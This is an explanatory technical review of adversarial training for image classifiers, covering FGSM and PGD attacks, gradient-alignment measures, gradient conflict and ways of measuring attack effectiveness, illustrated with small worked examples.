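# Gradient alignment, attack effectiveness and implicit gradient regularisation in adversarial training

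## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and the input gradient

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. At each step of training, an algorithm alters the inputs slightly to raise the model's error on them, and the model then learns from the altered inputs. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, and nearly all the evidence about how it works still comes from them. Most of that evidence comes from one dataset, CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes it as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for every pixel in each of three colour channels. Here, "pixel" means one of these numbers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

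### The loss and its two gradients

An image classifier turns an image x into one score per class, and then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The loss L measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct label y. Work on adversarial training mostly uses the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability p(y) that the model gives the correct class:

L(x) = −log p(y)

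A probability of 0.9 on the correct class gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

The loss depends on the image's pixels and the model's parameters θ (its weights), so it has a gradient with respect to each. Each gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel, or each parameter, increases. Ordinary training holds the image fixed and moves the parameters a small step against the parameter gradient, ∇θL, which lowers the loss. The input gradient, ∇ₓL, is computed with the model fixed and has one entry per pixel. An attacker who moves the pixels along it raises the loss.

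A single backpropagation pass can compute both gradients. It works backwards from the loss through the layers of the network, and continuing to the pixels gives the input gradient. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SORA*, which proposes a fast form of adversarial training, that this last step takes almost no extra computation.

For the cross-entropy loss, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the input gradient as

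∇ₓL = −(1 − p(y)) ∇ₓz(y) + Σ p(i) ∇ₓz(i)

where z(i) is the score for class i and the sum runs over the wrong classes. So a step along the input gradient tends to push down the score of the correct class and push up the scores of its rivals, with most weight on the rivals that already look plausible to the model. When the model is almost certain of the correct answer, every coefficient in the formula is close to zero, and the gradient all but vanishes. Croce and Hein tested one published CIFAR-10 defence whose input gradients were numerically zero at almost every pixel. A gradient-based attack got nowhere with it until they divided all the scores by a constant, which changes none of the model's decisions. Researchers call this gradient masking: the model looked robust only because its gradients misled the attack.

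### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input deliberately and slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. Formally, given an image x that the model classifies correctly, an adversarial example is any valid image within distance ε of x that the model puts in a different class. The difference between the two images is the perturbation δ, and ε is the perturbation budget.

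Most studies measure distance in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every value by up to ε. On CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255, about 3% of a pixel value's range. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, so an ℓ2 budget limits their combined size, and the attacker can concentrate them on a few pixels or spread them over many. The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5 or 128/255, which is nearly the same. Changing all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget.

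Changes this small can matter because there are so many of them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker raises pixels with positive weights by ε and lowers those with negative weights by the same amount. Each change then increases the output, which grows by εmn in total, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 pixels and ε = 8/255, the output grows by about 96 times the average weight size, although no pixel moves by more than about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

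### One gradient step or several

A deep network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it behaves linearly enough for the same trick to work, with the input gradient in place of the weights. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction of its gradient's sign:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x))

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) note in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that the attack will find the best perturbation within the budget if the input gradient is the same everywhere in that range. Where the gradient varies, its value at the original image only roughly indicates its value nearby.

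Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Under an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current, already perturbed image.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project back onto the budget: wherever the total change to a pixel exceeds ε, cut it back to ε. Keep every pixel between 0 and 1 as well.
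5. Repeat from the second step, N times in all.

PGD-10 uses ten steps, while FGSM is equivalent to one step of size ε from the original image. PGD performs gradient ascent on the loss, and the "descent" in its name refers to the negative loss. Under an ℓ2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks any perturbation that exceeds the budget.

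Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the case for training against PGD in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images and found that it ended in many different places with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they could not rule out isolated perturbations with a far higher loss.

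### Slope and curvature

How much loss an attack gains depends on the shape of the loss around the image, and a second-order Taylor expansion splits that shape into two parts. Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, use it in a form equivalent to

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇ₓL(x) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The slope term, ∇ₓL(x) · δ, is the sum over all pixels of the change in each pixel times its entry in the input gradient. It is the amount by which the attack would increase the loss if the gradient stayed constant. FGSM makes the slope term as large as an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows, which is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries.

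The curvature term, ½ δᵀHδ, accounts for how the gradient changes as the perturbation is applied. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which is 3,072 × 3,072 on CIFAR-10. The term is positive if the slope of the loss increases along the perturbation and negative if it decreases. Doubling the perturbation doubles the slope term and quadruples the curvature term, so curvature matters more at larger budgets. Together the two terms approximate the loss increase, which is the loss on the perturbed image minus the loss on the clean one.

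A made-up image with two pixels shows why this matters for the choice of attack. Suppose the loss gradient is 2 at the first pixel and −1 at the second, and the only curvature is a second derivative of −20 at the first pixel. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM raises the first pixel by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1. The slope term is 0.3 and the curvature term is −0.1, so the loss rises by 0.2. With a budget of 0.2, the slope term grows to 0.6 but the curvature term reaches −0.4. The loss still rises by only 0.2, because the larger step moves the first pixel past 0.1, where its contribution to the loss peaks. PGD with four steps of 0.05 raises the first pixel to 0.1 and keeps it there, lowers the second by the full 0.2, and increases the loss by 0.3.

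The expansion strictly requires second derivatives, but most image classifiers use ReLU units, which are not differentiable at zero. Li and Spratling therefore ran experiments on such networks to check their claims about curvature.

### Adversarial training as a min–max problem

Mądry and colleagues cast adversarial training as two nested optimisation problems:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

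E stands for the average over examples. The inner maximisation is the attack, which seeks the perturbation within the budget that most raises the current model's loss. The outer minimisation is training, which seeks parameters that keep the loss low under that attack.

The maximum is inside the average, so each image needs its own attack, and a new one each time it comes up in training because the parameters have changed. Finding the best perturbation is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. In practice, FGSM or PGD is used to approximate it.

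The outer loop then computes the parameter gradient on the perturbed images and updates the parameters as in ordinary training. This update might not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst perturbation changes with the parameters. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, which implies that if the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact, a step that ignores this change still goes in a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds for real networks, because their loss has kinks and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. The practical justification is that the loss under attack fell steadily when Mądry and colleagues trained networks this way.

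Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on an equal mix of the clean loss and the loss under FGSM. On MNIST this cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise that moved each pixel up or down by the full budget left it at 86.2%. Training with the min–max objective uses no clean images, only images perturbed by the strongest attack available. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2/255 from a random start, within a budget of 8/255. Their network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

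Training with PGD is also slow, because each step needs its own pass through the network to get an input gradient. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) estimates that training with N steps takes roughly N times as long as ordinary training. An epoch (one pass through the training set) of FGSM training takes about as long as two ordinary epochs, one for the attack and one for the parameter update. On the hardware used in the paper, an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 105 seconds with seven-step PGD and 25 seconds with FGSM, which is close to the ratio of four expected from eight passes against two.

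Catastrophic overfitting, a term from Wong and colleagues, is one of two failures of adversarial training with confusingly similar names. It occurs when accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to about zero during training while the model still resists the one-step attack it trains on. A stronger attack reveals the collapse even on the training images.

In robust overfitting, robust accuracy gradually falls on test images while it keeps rising on training images, with the same attack used throughout. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) documented this in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. In their main CIFAR-10 run, test error under PGD-10 reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate cut and had climbed to 51.4% by the end.

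A robust accuracy figure is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. The usual choice is now AutoAttack, an ensemble by Croce and Hein that combines two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, another gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys the 98 models that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On average, they classify 87.5% of clean images correctly and 53.4% under AutoAttack. The most robust model reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack.

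The attack and the defence both use the input gradient. This raises three questions. Does the perturbation an attack finds follow the gradient? How much does it increase the loss? How does training on perturbed images change the model, and which examples cause the change?

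## What it means for a perturbation to align with the gradient

Whether a perturbation aligns with the input gradient depends on where one computes the gradient and how one measures agreement. Work on adversarial training uses the word "alignment" for at least six comparisons, most of which are cosines between different pairs of vectors. The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths.

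| Name | One vector | The other vector |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation–gradient alignment | The perturbation | The input gradient at the clean image |
| Local gradient alignment | The input gradient at the clean image | The input gradient at a random point within the budget |
| PertAlign | The input gradient where the attack starts its step | The input gradient at the perturbed image |
| Singular-vector alignment | The perturbation | The direction in which the model's scores change most |
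| Class-direction alignment | An input gradient | The direction from the image to the nearest example of another class |
| FGSM–PGD cosine | The FGSM perturbation | The PGD perturbation |

### Signs and cosines

Li and Spratling count a pixel's perturbation as aligned with its gradient entry when the two have the same sign. Their product is then positive and adds to the slope term. FGSM maximises that term under an ℓ∞ budget by matching every sign. Under an ℓ2 budget, the natural measure is the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient, because the slope term equals that cosine times the lengths of the two vectors.

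A perturbation can have a higher cosine with the gradient than another but a smaller slope term. For a two-pixel image with gradient (2, 1) and an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the FGSM perturbation (ε, ε) has a cosine of 0.95 and a slope term of 3ε. The perturbation (ε, ε/2) has a cosine of 1 but a slope term of 2.5ε.

How far FGSM's cosine falls below 1 depends on how evenly the gradient spreads over the pixels. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, give the formula

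cos(δ, g) = ‖g‖₁ / (√d · ‖g‖₂)

where g is the input gradient, d is the number of pixels, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries and ‖g‖₂ is its length. The cosine is 1 only if all the entries have the same size. If they follow a normal distribution around zero, it is about 0.80. If one pixel out of 3,072 carries almost the whole gradient, it approaches 0.018, although every sign still matches. Mehouachi and Jabari treat (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)² as the effective number of pixels that carry the gradient. A low cosine for FGSM may therefore reflect a concentrated gradient and no fault in the attack.

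Counting matching signs has a different weakness, because it gives a pixel with a negligible gradient as much weight as one with a large gradient. A perturbation can match 3,071 signs out of 3,072 and still have a negative slope term if the remaining pixel's gradient is larger in magnitude than all the others combined.

### Gradient conflict

Both measures concern the slope term alone. Li and Spratling apply the same-sign rule to curvature as well. In the second-order expansion, each entry Hᵢⱼ of the Hessian multiplies the product δᵢδⱼ, so it adds to the loss when it has the same sign as that product. If every slope and curvature term were positive and every pixel used its full budget, the loss would rise by

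ε Σ |gᵢ| + (ε²/2) Σ |Hᵢⱼ|

where the first sum runs over pixels and the second over all pairs of pixels. Li and Spratling use this amount as the theoretical upper bound on the loss increase. An attack can reach it only if a single perturbation satisfies

- sign(gᵢ) = sign(δᵢ) for every pixel i, and
- sign(Hᵢⱼ) = sign(δᵢδⱼ) for every pair of pixels i and j.

Entries equal to zero contribute nothing and impose no condition. Otherwise, matching the gradient fixes all the attacker's signs, so the curvature terms all help the attack only if every Hᵢⱼ happens to have the same sign as gᵢgⱼ. On CIFAR-10, the attacker chooses 3,072 signs, while the Hessian has about 4.7 million distinct entries.

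Li and Spratling call a clash between these requirements gradient conflict. They consider it common in practice because the slope and curvature terms depend on the same perturbation. An attack must then sacrifice some terms to exploit others, so even the best possible attack falls short of the theoretical bound by an amount that depends only on the conflict.

Conflict can arise at a single pixel. If the second derivative there is negative, the second-order term lowers the loss whichever way the pixel moves, because δᵢ² is never negative. The attacker can only limit this reduction by moving the pixel less far, as PGD did in the earlier example with a second derivative of −20. A conflict between two pixels can be worse for FGSM, because moving one of them against its gradient may raise the loss more.

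Suppose again that the gradient is (2, 1), and that the Hessian has zeros on its diagonal and −3 in both off-diagonal entries. The loss increase is then

2δ₁ + δ₂ − 3δ₁δ₂

The slope terms are largest when both pixels are raised, while the curvature term is largest when they move in opposite directions. Li and Spratling use this pattern of signs to illustrate conflict. The table shows the two relevant perturbations at a large and a small budget.

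| Budget ε | Perturbation | Slope term | Curvature term | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1), from FGSM | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, −1) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1), from FGSM | 0.3 | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

With a budget of 1, FGSM gains nothing even though every sign matches the gradient. The best attack is (1, −1), which moves the second pixel against its gradient and gains 4. The theoretical bound is 6, so conflict leaves even the best attack 2 short of it. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM is the best attack and gains 0.27. At a budget of one third, FGSM and the attack that moves the second pixel against its gradient gain the same amount.

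The change in the gradient explains the difference. After a perturbation (δ₁, δ₂), the gradient is (2 − 3δ₂, 1 − 3δ₁), so once the first pixel has risen by more than a third, raising the second one lowers the loss. FGSM uses only the gradient at the clean image, so it still raises the second pixel by the full budget. At the FGSM point for a budget of 1, the gradient is (−1, −2), and its cosine with the original gradient is −0.8. For a budget of 0.1, the gradient is (1.7, 0.7), and the cosine is about 0.997. Aligning with the gradient at the clean image is enough for an effective attack only where the gradient barely changes over the distance the attack covers.

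A more general test uses the gradient at the perturbed image. Mehouachi and Jabari assume that the loss is convex around the image, so that the worst perturbation δ* uses the whole budget. Under an ℓ2 budget it then satisfies

δ* = ε ∇L(x + δ*) / ‖∇L(x + δ*)‖₂

which means that the worst perturbation points along the gradient it arrives at. The ℓ∞ counterpart requires each pixel's perturbation to have the same sign as the gradient at the perturbed image. The two-pixel loss is not convex, but its worst perturbation also uses the full budget at both pixels, so the test still applies. With a budget of 1, (1, −1) passes, because the gradient there is (5, −2), and FGSM's (1, 1) fails. Passing does not guarantee the best attack, though. The perturbation (−1, 1) also passes, with a gradient of (−1, 4), and gains only 2.

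One can look for δ* by starting from zero and repeatedly substituting the latest perturbation into the right-hand side. The first iteration gives an ordinary step along the gradient at x. Mehouachi and Jabari show that the procedure converges if 2ε‖H‖/‖g‖₂ is below 1, where ‖H‖ is the largest curvature in any direction. The condition is harder to meet when the budget is larger or the gradient is smaller, because the same curvature turns a short gradient further than a long one.

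### How far the gradient turns

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure the change directly. Their local gradient alignment is the average over images and random noise η of

cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))

where each pixel's noise is uniform between −ε and ε. No attack enters the definition. The value is 1 when the loss is linear throughout the budget, and about 0 when the gradients at two such points are nearly orthogonal. In a network they trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch as catastrophic overfitting set in. They also turned it into a training penalty called GradAlign.

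A value of 1 means that FGSM can find the best perturbation, but it does not measure how much that perturbation increases the loss. A loss with a steep constant slope and one with a gentle constant slope both score 1, because the cosine does not depend on the length of the gradient.

The value also depends on how far away the second point lies, so values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use similar noise. *The Scissors Effect* (2026), a study of attacks that transfer from one model to another, uses a similar cosine. It reports about 0.98 to 1.00 for robust models, compared with 0.85 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.64 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, both without robust training. In its comparison of twelve ImageNet models, the noise has a scale of 1/255, far below the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

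Random noise can also miss curvature that matters to an attack. Suppose the loss curves in only one direction, and moving along it changes all 3,072 pixels by equal amounts, some up and some down. An attack that uses its whole ℓ∞ budget in this direction moves 96 times as far along it as random noise typically does. The gradient could then change little under random noise but change direction sharply under attack.

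PertAlign, which Teymourian and colleagues introduced with SORA, measures the turn along the attack's own step. The attack starts from a point x′, which is the image plus random noise, and takes a step of size α in a direction v, usually the sign of the gradient. PertAlign is

cos(∇L(x′), ∇L(x′ + αv))

These are the gradients that the first two steps of PGD would use. If they agree, a second step adds little to the first. Adversarial training can obtain both with almost no extra computation, so PertAlign can be used to forecast collapse during training. Teymourian and colleagues observe that PertAlign is often lower than local gradient alignment for the same network, and attribute this to the high curvature of the loss in adversarial directions. In a collapsed network the gap disappears, which suggests that the loss has become highly curved in almost every direction.

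Their lemma connects PertAlign to the Hessian. With g as the gradient at the start of the step, and for small α,

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ‖(Hv)⊥‖² / ‖g‖²

where (Hv)⊥ is the part of Hv that is orthogonal to g. The reasoning is geometric:

1. After the step, the gradient is approximately g + αHv.
2. The part of Hv parallel to g makes the gradient longer or shorter without turning it.
3. The orthogonal part turns it through an angle of about α‖(Hv)⊥‖/‖g‖.
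4. For a small angle, 1 minus the cosine is about half the angle squared.

The same argument applies to local gradient alignment if v is a random direction.

In the two-pixel example, v is (1, 1) and Hv is (−3, −3). The part of Hv orthogonal to the gradient is (0.6, −1.2), so the formula gives 1 − PertAlign ≈ 0.18α². This predicts a cosine of 0.998 for a step of 0.1, close to the true 0.997, but 0.82 for a step of 1, where the true value is −0.8. The lemma therefore explains what PertAlign depends on when steps are small, but it approximates PertAlign poorly once the gradient has turned a long way.

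PertAlign, like the cosine, doesn't depend on the gradient's length. If Hv points exactly against g, the gradient shrinks along the step without turning. PertAlign then stays at 1 until the loss reaches its peak, where the attack has raised the loss by only half of what the slope term predicts. SORA's rule for choosing the step size accounts for this shrinkage, because it uses the ratio of the slope along v at the perturbed image to the slope along v at the start. When the loss is quadratic, the loss increase equals the slope term times the average of 1 and this ratio. In the two-pixel example, the ratio is −1 for a budget of 1, so the loss increases by 3 × 0 = 0. For a budget of 0.1, the ratio is 0.8 and the loss increases by 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

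### Sensitive directions and directions towards another class

Some studies compare perturbations with the dominant singular vector of the model's Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of every class score with respect to every pixel. A small perturbation δ changes the scores by about Jδ, so among all small perturbations of a given ℓ2 length, the one along this vector changes the scores most. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) argues that iterative attacks tend towards this direction.

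The input gradient generally doesn't point along the dominant right singular vector of J, the Jacobian of the scores with respect to the input. The gradient equals Jᵀu, where u is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, so it combines all the right singular vectors, each weighted by its singular value and by u's component along the corresponding left singular vector. For example, if the singular values are 3 and 1 and u's corresponding components are 0.2 and 0.98, the gradient's cosine with the dominant right singular vector is only 0.52. Multiplying the gradient by J and then by Jᵀ scales each component by the square of its singular value, which raises the cosine to 0.98. Repeating this is the power method, a standard way to compute a dominant singular vector.

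Roth and colleagues prove that training against PGD is equivalent to penalising the result of such an iteration under three conditions. The budget must lie inside a region where the ReLU network is exactly linear, the step before each projection must be infinitely large, and the attack must maximise the distance between the clean and perturbed scores. The proof does not cover attacks on the cross-entropy loss. They also measured perturbations from ten-step attacks on a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. With every training method they used, the perturbations aligned strongly with the dominant singular vectors and progressively less with the lower-ranked ones.

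They conclude that one input gradient approximates the dominant singular vector too poorly for single-step training to protect against iterative attacks. The dominant singular vector is the direction that changes the scores most, but some changes in the scores leave the correct class ahead. Where the cross-entropy loss is nearly linear, a step along its own gradient raises it at least as much as any other step of the same ℓ2 length. Measuring alignment with the singular vector can therefore show which sensitivity of the network an attack exploits, but not whether the attack is close to the worst one for the loss.

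The input gradient is specific to one image and one label, but sensitive directions can also be common to many images. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) used singular vectors of the Jacobians of hidden layers to construct a single perturbation to add to any image. A perturbation computed from only 64 images had a fooling rate above 60% on 50,000 images.

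Class-direction alignment, as measured in *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen, 2020), compares the input gradient with a direction towards another class instead of with a perturbation. The gradient is that of the nearest wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, and the direction runs from the image to the closest possible example of that wrong class. Real datasets do not contain this example, so a generative network has to approximate it.

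If a model is linear around each of two examples from neighbouring classes, and its nearest decision boundary lies between the classes, the sum of the examples' distances to the boundary equals the distance between them times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line joining them. One of the test datasets consists of two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3, a gap of 0.3. If the gradient points straight from one sphere to the other, the cosine is 1 and the average distance to the boundary is 0.15, the largest possible.

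The link with robustness is looser on image datasets. The table gives average cosines from Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues and the ℓ∞ budget at which PGD reduces accuracy to 50%. Pixel values range from −1 to 1 in these experiments, so the budgets are twice as large as they would be on a 0-to-1 scale.

| Dataset and training | Cosine | Budget for 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.075 | 0.171 |
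| MNIST, rewarded for class-direction alignment | 0.592 | 0.325 |
| MNIST, PGD | 0.181 | 0.554 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10, rewarded for class-direction alignment | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.041 | 0.023 |

Rewarding alignment during training made the models more robust, and PGD training raised alignment without rewarding it. Yet the most aligned MNIST model was much less robust than the PGD-trained one. Among models trained with PGD at different budgets, the correlation between alignment and robustness was 0.996 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.280 on a set of chest X-rays.

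Related work compares the gradient with directions other than the one towards another class. *DeepDefense* (2025) trains the input gradient to lie along the image itself, so that perturbations orthogonal to the image leave the loss unchanged to first order, though perturbations along the image can still raise it. Other researchers use the term "perceptually aligned gradients" for gradients that follow the structures in an image that matter for the task. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) cites evidence that robust models tend to have such gradients and that training for them can make a model more robust. All these measures describe what a model has learned to respond to, not whether an attack maximises the loss. If the loss is perfectly linear, for example, FGSM is optimal even when the gradient does not point towards another class.

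### Comparing two attacks

The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations addresses that question more directly, because it compares a one-step perturbation with a multi-step one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked it during FGSM training and found that it dropped along with local gradient alignment when the network collapsed.

In the two-pixel example with a budget of 1, PGD with steps of 0.25 first raises both pixels to 0.5. The second entry of the gradient is negative by then, so PGD starts lowering the second pixel while it continues to raise the first. It reaches (1, −1) on the eighth step. The cosine between this perturbation and FGSM's (1, 1) is 0. PGD's perturbation has a cosine of only 0.32 with the gradient at the clean image, compared with 0.95 for FGSM's, yet it raises the loss by 4 and FGSM's does not raise it.

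A high FGSM–PGD cosine means that PGD's extra steps hardly changed the direction. It does not prove that either attack found the worst perturbation, since both rely on gradients and gradient masking can make both miss it. A low cosine does not necessarily mean that one attack is weaker, which can only be determined by comparing how much each perturbation increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues found in repeated PGD runs that perturbations pointing in different directions can do almost equal damage.

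## How the effectiveness of an attack is measured

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of images the model misclassifies after the attack has altered them within a stated perturbation budget. Robust accuracy is the share the model still classifies correctly. Both depend only on whether the predicted label is correct, so neither measures how much an attack raises the loss.

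An attack's success rate doesn't measure how much the attack raises the loss. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. One attack lowers this to 0.45 and raises a rival class to 0.5, while another lowers it to 0.01. Both change the predicted label, so both count as successes, but the first raises the cross-entropy loss by 0.69 and the second by 4.5. An attack that lowers the probability to 0.51 counts as a failure, although it raises the loss by 0.57. If the model only just classifies an image correctly, with 0.46 for the correct class and 0.45 for a rival, an attack that shifts 0.02 from the correct class to the rival counts as a success but raises the loss by only 0.04.

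The difference matters in adversarial training because the parameter update depends on the loss on the perturbed image, whether or not the label has changed.

Success rates also depend on the budget, ε. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) warns that an attack can do well at one value of ε and badly at another. Rankings of defences depend on the budget too. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 CIFAR-10 defences and found that 17 moved by at least five places in the ranking when the ℓ2 budget differed from the value RobustBench uses.

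### Vulnerability and loss increase

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier et al., 2019) defines two quantities that people tend to conflate when they measure an attack by its success rate. Adversarial vulnerability is the probability that some perturbation within the budget changes the model's prediction, and adversarial damage is the average increase in loss after an attack.

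Vulnerability is a property of the model alone. An attack proves that an image is vulnerable if it finds a suitable perturbation, but such a perturbation may exist even when the attack fails. The share of predictions an attack changes is therefore only a lower bound on vulnerability.

Damage depends on the choice of loss. With the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, damage is the drop in accuracy. This can be smaller than vulnerability, because a change from one wrong class to another does not lower accuracy. Suppose a model classifies eight images out of ten correctly, and suitable perturbations can change the predicted class for five of those eight and for one of the other two. Vulnerability is then 60%, but accuracy falls by only 50 percentage points. Damage and vulnerability are equal if the model makes no mistakes on clean images.

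Damage measured by cross-entropy loss can change differently from damage measured by accuracy. In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the error rate on clean test images fell throughout training, while the cross-entropy on the same images rose from about epoch 40. They advise caution in substituting one measure for the other.

They also note that rescaling a network's weights can change how much an attack raises the cross-entropy loss without changing any decision. In a two-class model, suppose an attack moves the correct class from 2 points ahead of its rival to 1 point behind. The loss rises by 1.19. If rescaling doubles all the scores, the same perturbation moves the correct class from 4 points ahead to 2 behind, and the loss rises by 2.11. A larger loss increase on one model therefore does not show that the attack worked better on that model. Dividing the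 increase by the largest one achievable on the same model makes the comparison fairer.

### Two ways to divide the loss increase

Li and Spratling propose two denominators. Theoretical effectiveness divides the loss increase by the second-order bound that an attack would reach if no gradient terms conflicted:

E [ (L(x + δ) − L(x)) / (ε Σ |gᵢ| + (ε²/2) Σ |Hᵢⱼ|) ]

Practical effectiveness divides it by the loss increase from a strong reference attack, PGD with 50 steps, whose perturbation is δ₅₀ here:

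E [ (L(x + δ) − L(x)) / (L(x + δ₅₀) − L(x)) ]

Li and Spratling regard theoretical effectiveness as the ideal measure but use practical effectiveness in their experiments, because they cannot compute the bound for a real network. One backward pass gives the slopes, but the curvature sum requires the absolute value of every entry in the Hessian. Software can multiply a Hessian by a vector without building the whole matrix, but recovering every entry this way takes one multiplication per pixel value, or 3,072 for each CIFAR-10 image. The Taylor expansion also continues past the second order, and its third-order term has about 29 billion products.

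A ReLU network's scores are linear in the pixels away from the kinks, so the Hessian contains only the curvature that comes from turning scores into a loss. Li and Spratling show that it does not include the abrupt changes in the gradient at the kinks. An attack that crosses many kinks could therefore exceed a bound computed from this Hessian.

The two measures are linked by the best possible attack:

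gain / bound = (gain / best gain) × (best gain / bound)

The last factor depends only on gradient conflict. Practical effectiveness excludes it because the reference attack is subject to the same conflict as the attack under test. If PGD-50 finds the best perturbation, practical effectiveness equals the middle factor, which is the share of the achievable loss increase that the attack produces.

The two-pixel example with gradient (2, 1) and off-diagonal second derivatives of −3 is small enough to compute in full. Its best perturbation always lies at a corner of the budget, so the table uses the best corner as the reference.

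| Budget ε | Perturbation | Loss increase | Bound | Best corner | Theoretical effectiveness | Practical effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1), from FGSM | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, −1) | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1), from FGSM | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

FGSM's theoretical effectiveness in this example is (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), so it falls as soon as the budget ε exceeds zero. Its practical effectiveness stays at 1 up to a budget of one third, where its theoretical effectiveness is only 0.5 even though no attack can do better. A low theoretical value may therefore reflect the shape of the loss rather than a weakness in the attack. A practical value of 1 does not show how much the loss could be increased.

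### When the reference attack falls short

Practical effectiveness depends on PGD-50 coming close to the best perturbation. Li and Spratling checked this by increasing the number of steps. Robust accuracy and the loss on training images both levelled off by 50 steps, but the loss on validation images was still rising at 200 steps, the most they tried. This did not affect their results, because they measured effectiveness on training images only, but the same ratio on unseen images would somewhat overstate an attack's effectiveness. They acknowledge that stronger attacks than PGD exist, but describe the difference in loss as trivial.

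More steps do not help if PGD has settled on an inferior perturbation. In the two-pixel example with a budget of 1, PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches (−1, 1) if it starts from (−0.5, 0.9). It gains 2 there, and further steps do not move it. If this result is the reference, an attack that gains 2 gets a perfect score of 1, and the best attack, which gains 4, scores 2. Running PGD from several random starts and keeping the best result reduces the risk of using a poor reference.

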